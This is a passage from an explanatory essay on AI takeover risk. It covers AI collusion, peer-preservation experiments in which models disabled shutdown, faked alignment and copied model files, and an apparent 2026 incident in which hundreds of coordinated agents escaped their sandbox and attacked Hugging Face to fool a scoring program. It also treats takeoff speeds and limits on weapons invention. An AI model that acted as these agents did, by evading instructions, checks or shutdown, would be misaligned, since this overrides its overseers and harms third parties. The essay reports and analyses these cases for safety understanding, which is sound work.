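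Finnveden favoured offering deals, but he didn't think people could rely on them. He put the chance that humanity would credibly offer a large share of future resources at below 50%, even if the offer would prevent a takeover. The AIs could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after their victory, so they wouldn't need to trust one another's promises. Once AIs were capable enough, people might also be unable to tell which of two AIs accusing each other was lying. Davidson accepted that superintelligences would eventually negotiate well enough to pursue useful deals, while people might fail to pursue them.

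Until 2026 this argument relied mostly on comparisons with human conspiracies. Experiments have since provided some direct evidence. *Peer preservation* is when one AI model acts to protect another, for example from shutdown. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all the models tested did this, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. Nobody had given them that goal. Their methods included making deliberate errors, disabling the shutdown process, pretending to be aligned and copying the files that contain a model.

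The experiments count against assuming that AIs will treat one another as rivals by default, but they don't show that AIs form alliances against people. Fortune (2026) reports that the University of California researchers who studied the behaviour thought the models might be imitating human concern for others, or might be generally reluctant to harm other agents. A model with that reluctance might protect people too.

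### The Hugging Face break-in

A much larger case of unplanned cooperation took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. It ran many copies of the models as agents, each working through a task on its own for hours or days. The agents were not supposed to communicate with one another or access the internet, but they found ways to do both. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

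METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research at OpenAI's invitation (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

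The agents divided up the work, and some gave orders that dozens of others followed. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds, but METR found only one that refused to take part. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that had considered telling a human. None of them told anyone, in some cases because they saw no easy way to reach a person.

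This weakens Davidson's hope that an AI might inform on the others, since hundreds had the opportunity. But nobody had offered them a reward for informing or given them an obvious way to report what they saw. The attackers also weren't rivals, since about 95% were copies of one internal research model and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which the company taught models to work in teams. Agents from competing developers, with different training and conflicting goals, might cooperate much less readily.

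The agents also sometimes failed to coordinate. They got in one another's way, and one complained on the board that another had ignored its requests to pause. They misunderstood their situation too. Most had already found the correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would reject answers obtained that way, and many attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the program. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

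The incident also provides a rare record of how long people take to notice a group of AIs acting against instructions:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents using a message board during a test; they advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared service, which fails; OpenAI begins a security response and later rebuilds the service |
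| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |

The dates come from the same OpenAI account and from OpenAI's technical report. The victim announced the attack within five days of the break-in. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible, nearly eight weeks after one of its teams first saw the behaviour that led to the attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

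The delay came more from misunderstanding the warning signs than from a lack of them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand how important the message board was. This resembles the ignored warnings in *AI 2027*, though these agents had no secret plan to seize power.

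Hugging Face's response to the attack gives Buterin's argument some support. OpenAI (2026) credited the company's security team and its AI agents with detecting and stopping the attack. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face first tried to investigate with a leading American model, but the model's safety restrictions kept it from helping because it couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The defenders had access to a less restricted AI from a competitor when they needed it, which is the kind of diversity Buterin wants.

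The defenders can't take all the credit for stopping the attack. METR found that many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons it couldn't determine. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Safety restrictions also hampered the defenders, while the attackers were working with reduced restrictions.

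The incident is weak evidence about a hostile superintelligence. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm anyone, and faulty tasks that could not be solved as intended had pushed them to look for ways to cheat. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the attacker "wasn't trying to break things" and had acted with some caution. METR saw frequent attempts to get past automated checks but very little effort to hide from people. A superintelligence that meant to kill everyone would have good reason to avoid overloading a server or leaving tens of thousands of messages behind, so it might give people less warning than these agents gave OpenAI. However, OpenAI might have noticed the agents sooner if it had used its normal safeguards.

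METR's findings also have limits. It had six days at OpenAI, which decided the period and questions the investigation would cover. The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled it.

The attack killed nobody, but companies still reacted once they understood what had happened. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", shut away the research model that had driven it, and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. Platformer reports that the chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open defensive tools, partly because Hugging Face had not been able to use the leading American models. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort against restrictions on open models.

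## How fast AI capabilities could rise

A fast takeoff would make a six-month lead over rivals much more valuable. If AI improved ten times as fast as it does today, those six months would bring five years of progress at today's pace.

Warnings would be less useful at that speed. Nearly eight weeks passed between OpenAI first seeing its agents' message board and discovering that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. A delay that long would then bring about a year and a half of progress, so the company would be trying to contain a much more capable system than the one its staff first noticed. Defences are harder to speed up, because somebody has to manufacture and install every air filter and disease detector. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would then face one hard-to-reverse decision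 after another.

### The self-improvement loop

Good's idea of an intelligence explosion relies on a feedback loop, which researchers now call recursive self-improvement:

1. A company uses AI to do part of its AI research, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. The research improves algorithmic efficiency, which means that the company needs less computation to reach a given level of ability.
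3. The company uses the savings to train a more capable model on the same hardware.
4. The new model does more of the research, and does it better, so the next improvement may come sooner.

The gains in the second step have been large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

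Many technologies have a loop of this kind. Better computers help engineers design better computers, for example. The loop speeds up on its own only if each improvement helps research more than it uses up the easy discoveries. Imagine a company with a fixed stock of chips, where AI does all the research. Each time the company doubles its algorithmic efficiency, it can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling is harder to find and takes *k* times as much work as the last one. It therefore takes *k*/2 times as long. If *k* is less than 2, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and if *k* is more than 2, each takes longer. Two runs with invented numbers start at the same speed and soon diverge:

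| Doubling of efficiency | Work grows 1.5-fold each time | Work grows threefold each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 7 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5 months | 41 months |
| Fifth | 4 months | 61 months |
| Total for five | 3 years | 13 years |
| Total for ten | Under 4 years | 113 years |

Taken literally, the accelerating run would reach infinite efficiency after 48 months. That can't happen, so something would have to slow it down before then.

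Cunningham and his eight co-authors, all economists, express the condition in percentages. Past discoveries affect the rate of new ones directly, by making them easier or harder to find. They also affect it through the loop, by making AI more capable. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency changes the rate of discovery by *s*% directly and raises AI ability by *a*%, and each 1% of ability raises the rate of discovery by *b*%. Progress accelerates by itself if

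s + a × b > 1.

The total is about 1.4 in the accelerating run above and about 0.4 in the fading one. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, it is well below 1, so steady progress requires more and more researchers. On this account, an intelligence explosion might not happen even if AI did all the research, because ideas could become harder to find faster than the AI improved. Good, by contrast, wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

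### What could slow the loop

The numbers in the condition can also change as the loop runs. Suppose that training a model takes two steps of 50 days each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that step ten times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 55, but making it infinitely fast would only cut it to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that ends this way a "growth spurt". Human checking can limit progress in the same way. According to the technology news site The Decoder, human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

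Researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a million AIs doing research shared the computers that now serve a few thousand people, each would have very little computing. They might choose their experiments much better than people do, but nobody knows how far good judgement can replace computing. Economists have tried to estimate this from companies' past spending, but the results are inconclusive.

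Some discoveries only help in larger training runs, so a company that found a hundred of them might still have to wait for more chips. Higher revenue from better AI could pay for the chips, but this second feedback loop is slower because data centres take time to build. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### A sudden jump or a gradual rise

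People who accept this loop still expect very different takeoffs. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that the key issue is the return on reinvested intelligence, meaning how much ability a mind gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. He thinks the return could be high enough for a sudden jump, and his main evidence is human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do far more, such as travel to the Moon. Evolution also didn't need longer and longer to produce each improvement.

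Christiano replied that chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at technology, so natural selection did little to improve that ability until human ancestors began to benefit from it. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for useful abilities and would exploit a small gain as soon as it appeared.

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argued that somebody will build an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone builds one that is excellent at it. Companies would already be using the mediocre one to speed up their work, so the excellent one would arrive in a world that was changing quickly. He predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At the usual growth rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes more than 20 years. Christiano called his prediction a slow takeoff, though the world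 economy has never grown that fast.

Yudkowsky doubts that people would get this warning from the economy. Regulation and slow adoption could keep AI out of most industries until one laboratory had a far more powerful system. Even if researchers measuring capabilities every month saw a smooth rise, it could seem sudden to a parliament that needs two years to pass a law.

Hanson expects the whole economy to speed up together. In "Economics of the Singularity" (2008), he estimated that the human population or economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years with industry. Another acceleration of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between a week and a month. Hanson's takeoff could therefore be faster than Christiano's, but so many firms and countries would take part that no single AI could easily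 get far ahead of the rest. His pattern rests on only two past transitions, though, and people had to learn farming and industry from one another over generations, whereas a company can copy a new AI onto all its computers within hours and keep it from everyone else.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. They argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, will determine the pace. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because the large savings came only after owners rearranged whole buildings around small electric motors. Businesses seem to be adopting AI slowly as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

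Slow adoption limits a hostile AI less than it limits a hospital or bank, which has to satisfy regulators and customers before it uses a new system. An AI breaking into a hospital's network wouldn't wait for approval. AI companies also adopt their own tools very quickly. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. But an AI that needed robots or factories would still have to build its own or wait for people to build them and hand over control.

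### How much AI research AI already does

Until recently this debate had to rely on analogies with evolution and economic history. AI now does enough AI research that its contribution can be measured, but companies hold most of the data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that outsiders depend almost entirely on the incomplete information companies volunteer.

In August 2026, Anthropic's AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic says that Claude "leads" this work, and puts the share for February at under 1%. It used its own models to make the ratings.

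A 26% share would make research only about 1.35 times as fast, assuming that the share measures working time, Claude finishes its part instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole would then take 74% as long (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). The true speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead. It could be lower if finished work has to wait for a person to check it or for a computer to become free.

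Other measures have risen just as steeply. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that AI wrote a few percent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test 15 months later.

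AI has done less well at finding new improvements to a system that experts have already refined. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had already made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It then had six AI models start from a highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000. That would pay people for about four such gains, but the models made only small contributions. Most of the human work had also gone into ideas that failed.

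The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic's figures are much less alarming than they look. He says the company has shown only faster coding under human control, and that matching people at everything will take new ideas. He is right that the share of code is weak evidence of who had the ideas. But the 26% figure covers whole pieces of research done with only high-level supervision, which is harder to dismiss as faster coding.

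### Whether progress is speeding up by itself

Cunningham and colleagues used data like these to estimate whether the loop was strong enough to sustain itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. Their calculation, simplified, has three steps:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more effort should bring about 15% more efficiency.
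2. About 15% more efficiency raises a model's score by one point.
3. Each extra point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive to pay for the next one.

Anthropic's best public model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's engineers went from getting little clear benefit from Claude to reporting that it made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), whereas 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The economists concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. They also thought the engineers had probably overstated their gain. However, the return on the last few points could have been much higher than the average over all 16.

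The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Much of the gap between the two estimates could come from uncertainty about how much AI raises productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported becoming only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If the economists had used those figures instead of the fourfold gain, they would have estimated that the loop was about three to seven times too weak to sustain itself.

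Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's argument that AI could automate only short stretches of research, that discoveries were becoming harder to find, and that each advance needed far more money and computing than the last. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. Anthropic's September findings seemed to support this, because the company reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

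Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a later METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that Anthropic acknowledged its pace might have doubled.

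Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders also can't check METR's conclusion, because METR relied on Anthropic's private measure of ability and Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. People would need that analysis most to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

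METR's finding seriously weakens Naam's claim that progress hadn't accelerated, but a doubled pace doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. If the pace stayed at twice its old level, ten years of progress would take five, but progress wouldn't keep accelerating. For the loop to sustain itself, progress would have to keep speeding up even if the company stopped adding researchers and chips. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, two economists whose argument Noahpinion also describes, doubt that it would. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, which suggests that the research has been getting harder and that rising spending has masked this.

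The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it has at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by his account they have since solved one of the field's most famous open problems in 88 hours. He thinks both subjects reward a tireless search for discoveries that people have missed. The comparison is promising for tasks that a computer can check in seconds, such as making code run faster. It is less convincing for new designs for large models, because a researcher may have to train a model to test each one.

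### A year's progress in five weeks

Chan, Winter and colleagues warned in September 2026 that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. A few thousand people now do the most advanced AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Chan and colleagues think preliminary evidence suggests that this extra labor could outweigh both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate.

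Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports modelling in which progress becomes ten times faster within about 18 months after AI has taken over all the research. At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the pace rose by a constant percentage each month, the 18 months would contain nearly six years of today's progress. This is much slower than a takeoff of hours or days, but it would leave governments little time to react.

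Training time may limit the pace. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that training a large model takes three months or more, so a company couldn't train a new model from scratch in each five-week "year". It could instead improve an existing model or use more efficient methods to shorten training. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut a 90-day run to nine days if the model stayed the same size, but companies have usually used such gains to train more capable models.

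Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably close to the turning point for an intelligence explosion, but they don't claim that one is certain or has already started. They think limited hardware, work that resists automation or diminishing returns could stop the process, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports. To give people more warning, they want governments to place auditors inside AI companies and make the companies report how much research they have automated. They also suggest limiting how fast capabilities can grow.

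Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay, thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. A slow takeoff might therefore only delay when a hostile AI could defeat humanity, though people could use the extra years to prepare.

### Faster at software than at everything else

An intelligence explosion could also be limited to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help AI research from those useful in the wider economy, and the loop needs only the first kind. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in work that computers can check quickly, such as programming, games and mathematics. Progress might spread from there if, for example, an AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Otherwise, AI could improve quickly in those fields and slowly in messier ones.

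The difference affects how an AI might attack. An AI that had advanced rapidly only in programming might be able to break into a power company's computers within months of the start of takeoff. It might still be no better than a human expert at running a factory or developing a biological weapon. Developing the weapon would also depend on how quickly the AI could carry out laboratory experiments.

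## Whether new weapons could be invented without slow experiments

A superintelligence that wanted a decisive new weapon would have to design it, build it and find out whether it worked. The fastest scenarios assume that it could do most of this by thinking, and that one of its first attempts would succeed. Otherwise it would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

Suppose a project takes *n* rounds of design and testing, and each round needs *h* weeks of thought and preparation and *w* weeks of waiting for a result. The total time is

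T = n × (h + w).

As an invented example, a human team might need 40 rounds of experiments, each with four weeks of thought and two weeks of waiting for results, for a total of 240 weeks. An AI that thinks instantly and chooses its experiments well enough to need only ten rounds would take 20 weeks. That is twelve times as fast, but still nearly five months. To finish within days, the AI would have to do almost no experiments or find ones that take only hours.

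A long weapons project would rule out extinction within days of takeoff and give people more time to notice the work, but it wouldn't slow the attack itself.

### The case for getting it right almost first time

Yudkowsky's main precedent is protein folding. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict these shapes without a computer the size of a planet. He says he heard this less after DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes in 2020 about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

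AlphaFold shows that a program can sometimes replace years of laboratory work with a quick calculation. However, DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein shapes that experimenters had measured over about five decades, and nobody has a similar archive for kinds of machine that don't yet exist.

*Contra EY* also points out that AlphaFold 2 predicted a single stable shape for each protein, although real proteins move and change with their surroundings, and that it ignored the other molecules that proteins bind to. AlphaFold 3 partly fixed the problem of missing molecules in 2024. Even a perfect prediction of shape wouldn't show whether a new molecular machine would work. But one commenter suggested that an AI could avoid the proteins that are hard to predict by building a more complicated design out of many simple, predictable pieces, much as human engineers prefer standard parts.

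An AI might also learn far more from each experiment. If a failed prototype had 1,000 possible explanations, checking them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. Tests that each ruled out half of the remaining explanations would find the right one in ten, and tests with ten distinguishable results could find it in three. A very capable scientist might keep finding such experiments, provided that existing theory was good enough to predict the result under each explanation.

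Finally, an AI with enough equipment could run thousands of experiments at once. This would greatly reduce the number of rounds needed when the experiments don't depend on one another's results.

### What more intelligence might not speed up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed the main obstacles in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He expected AI to speed up science enormously, but he named five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

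- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and hardware takes time to build.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, and an AI might do only slightly better.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the need for other people's consent slow many projects down.
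- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

A hostile AI could ignore laws on safety and consent, though it might have to work slowly to avoid attention. The other four limits would apply to it as much as to anyone. Amodei added that these limits weaken over time, because an AI could invent quicker methods, such as a test on cells that replaces a long animal study.

He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years' worth in a single year. He argued that experiments take time, and that researchers must test and redesign some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. His forecast is about medicine, with willing human partners, so an AI plotting against humans might progress more slowly.

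Noisy results mean more experiments are needed. If a test gives the wrong answer a fifth of the time, running it five times and taking the majority result cuts the error to about 6%. An AI can't make a single unreliable result reliable by reasoning about it, but it can run the repeats at the same time if it has the equipment.

*Contra EY* estimates from the history of technology that an AI would need at least 30 years to build machines that could replace human hands. The Wright brothers took four years to build a successful aeroplane, and mass production began 23 years later. Mass-produced mRNA vaccines came 36 years after researchers first made the molecule in a laboratory. Faster projects, such as an American jet fighter designed and built in 143 days during the Second World War, relied on decades of earlier work.

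These histories probably exaggerate the delay. Commenters objected that people had neglected some of the inventions, such as submarines, for long periods, and that few researchers worked on others. Inventors also spent much of the time making products cheap enough to sell, which a hostile AI might not care about. If Amodei's tenfold acceleration applied, 30 years would shrink to three.

Testing a new vaccine can take much longer than designing it. Moderna produced its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but trials took most of the rest of 2020. An attacker could skip the safety trials, but it would still need to know that its weapon worked, especially if a failure would expose it.

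### The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that tiny machines could build things by putting molecules in place one at a time, as a factory robot positions parts. Some of these machines would be able to copy themselves. If each made one copy a day, a single machine would become more than a billion in 30 days. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by the researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, imagined a desktop factory that would turn natural gas or similar materials into diamond-like products.

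Yudkowsky's scenario of simultaneous deaths relies on machines of this kind, which would be built by simpler machines made of protein. It requires that such machines be possible and that an AI could make them work with very little trial and error.

Some critics dispute the first requirement. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers would be too thick and sticky to handle single atoms. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. *grey goo is unlikely* raises objections to machines that would outcompete living cells in the open. A microscopic machine can't keep one part much hotter than another, so it couldn't melt its materials as a 3D printer does. It would also struggle to find rare ingredients, since even algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron. These objections rule out some designs, but not every machine an AI might build from common materials.

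The second requirement is easier to examine, because people have tried the first steps. *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots*, by the pseudonymous physicist titotal (2023), reviewed attempts at mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by pushing molecules into place. The Nanofactory Collaboration had planned to master this with diamond by 2023 and sell its factories by 2030, but almost all its published work was theory and computer simulations.

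One of these simulations modeled the very basic task of placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and pulling the tool away. This is hard because the atoms have to stick to the tool. titotal compares it to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then tearing your hand free. In the simulation, the better of two tools pulled the atoms away four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, the same tool left them on the surface every time.

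The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Individual atoms on its surface were so hard to see that the researchers couldn't have told whether a placement had worked. They switched to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. A superintelligence might have foreseen the imaging problem from earlier papers, but the conflicting simulations would have been harder to settle by thought. An exact quantum calculation quickly becomes impossible as a system grows. Describing 300 particles that can each be in just two states can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers therefore use approximations, which can still take a supercomputer days or weeks.

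titotal called the field "fairly dead" and guessed that Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Readers objected that this said little about a superintelligence. The guess does assume that no intelligence explosion takes place. A small project with one experimental team is also weak evidence of how hard the problem would be for a million tireless researchers.

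The field has revived since then. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, has published a new method. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how it reverses the usual arrangement of an atomic-scale microscope. Molecules standing on a surface serve as the tools, and the chip above them is what is being built.

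In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method to place nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X on silicon, at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They placed a single pair successfully in 184 of 197 attempts (93%), and their success rates for three harder steps ranged from 84% to 97%.

These experiments also show how far calculation could guide the work. To release the carbon, the tool had to break one chemical bond and leave another intact. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the two bonds differed in strength by only about 1%, too little to predict confidently which would break. In the experiments, the right one nearly always broke. In related work on bare silicon, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar tool left its carbon behind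 only 54% of the time and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead.

They then wanted a tool that would only remove silicon. Their calculations suggested replacing one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which would hold more tightly. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 tests. A better theorist might have found the change sooner, with fewer failed tools, but would still have wanted to test it.

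Both papers come from a company that hopes to sell the technology, and Blue and colleagues state that their data are not public. If the results hold up, titotal's description of the field is out of date. These patterns are still very far from a self-copying machine. With a 93% success rate per step, ten steps in a row would all succeed about 48% of the time, and 100 steps about 0.07% of the time. A machine that took a million steps would need an extremely low error rate or a way to repair its mistakes. Blue and colleagues took a first step toward repair by removing a stray silicon atom.

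### A simulation of fast and slow discovery

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), the pharmaceutical researcher Hendrik Luuk built a computer model of research to test whether intelligence alone could produce a fast takeoff. A simulated researcher faces 100 possible discoveries, mixed in most scenarios with many more dead ends. Some discoveries can be tested only after others have been made. The researcher tests one idea at a time and gets a yes or no each time.

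Intelligence is the chance, *β*, that the researcher picks the best idea available. Otherwise it picks at random. An ordinary researcher has a *β* of 0.1 and a superintelligence 0.9. A test takes one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. Luuk ran each scenario 100 times and measured the average time until no useful discoveries were left:

| Scenario | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligence | Speed-up |
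|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: most knowledge already available, no added dead ends | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Noisy: the same, with three dead ends per possible discovery | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital: little knowledge, nine dead ends per possible discovery | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Physical: little knowledge, nine dead ends per possible discovery | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

The superintelligence gains little on the easy problem because the ordinary researcher wastes few tests. It gains much more on the noisy problem, but mainly because the ordinary researcher is slower there. Luuk argues that a fast takeoff through physical invention needs both a large speed-up and a short total time, and that these conflict because the problems where intelligence helps most are also those that need slow experiments.

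The size of the speed-up follows largely from the chosen levels of intelligence. If a share *r* of the available ideas would work, a researcher picks a good one with probability β + (1 − β)r, so the speed-up is

(0.9 + 0.1r) / (0.1 + 0.9r).

This is about 1.7 when half the ideas would work and 6.2 when one in 20 would, and it can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine. Luuk tried a much weaker baseline, with a *β* of 0.009, which made the superintelligence about 55 times as fast in the physical scenario. Nobody knows which baseline describes human scientists.

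The long total time is an assumption too. A physical test takes 100 units, so the superintelligence's 979 units equal about ten tests in a row, and the ordinary researcher's 8,753 equal about 88. If a test takes a month, the superintelligence needs ten months and the ordinary researcher about seven years. If a test takes a day, the superintelligence needs ten days and the ordinary researcher about three months. The speed-up is the same in both cases, so the model can't show whether invention would be quick without a separate estimate of how long each test takes. Luuk acknowledges that a large speed-up and a short total time occur together in the digital scenario.

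The model also leaves out several ways a superintelligence could save time, such as running tests in parallel, settling several questions with one experiment or inventing a faster instrument. If the ideas didn't depend on one another, even an ordinary researcher who could test ten at once might need only about nine rounds, nearly as few as the superintelligence. Luuk replies that some experiments depend on earlier results and that a new method has to be tested before anyone can rely on it. He concedes that experiments after that test could be much faster, and that his simulation ignores this.

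The part of the result that survives these criticisms is that an invention requiring ten experiments in sequence, each taking a month, will take at least ten months. An AI could not invent a weapon that required them in an afternoon. But this limit would offer little protection against an AI that could wait a year, or one that needed only existing knowledge and hacked machines.

Adding compulsory approvals to the digital scenario increased the superintelligence's time from 10.5 to 51.5 units, a factor of 4.9, and the ordinary researcher's from 90 to 146, a factor of 1.6. The superintelligence slowed more in proportion because it had spent so little time on dead ends to begin with. The approvals would delay a hostile AI only if it couldn't forge or bypass them, which is why Luuk favours physical keys and sign-off by several people.

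### What a trial with laboratory novices can tell us

The 2026 paper *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of virology tasks in a laboratory. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. The main measure was completion of the core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group achieved.

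Those percentages are about four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it, so two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although chance could explain the differences. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest benefit even from the models it tested, which were more than a year old by late 2026.

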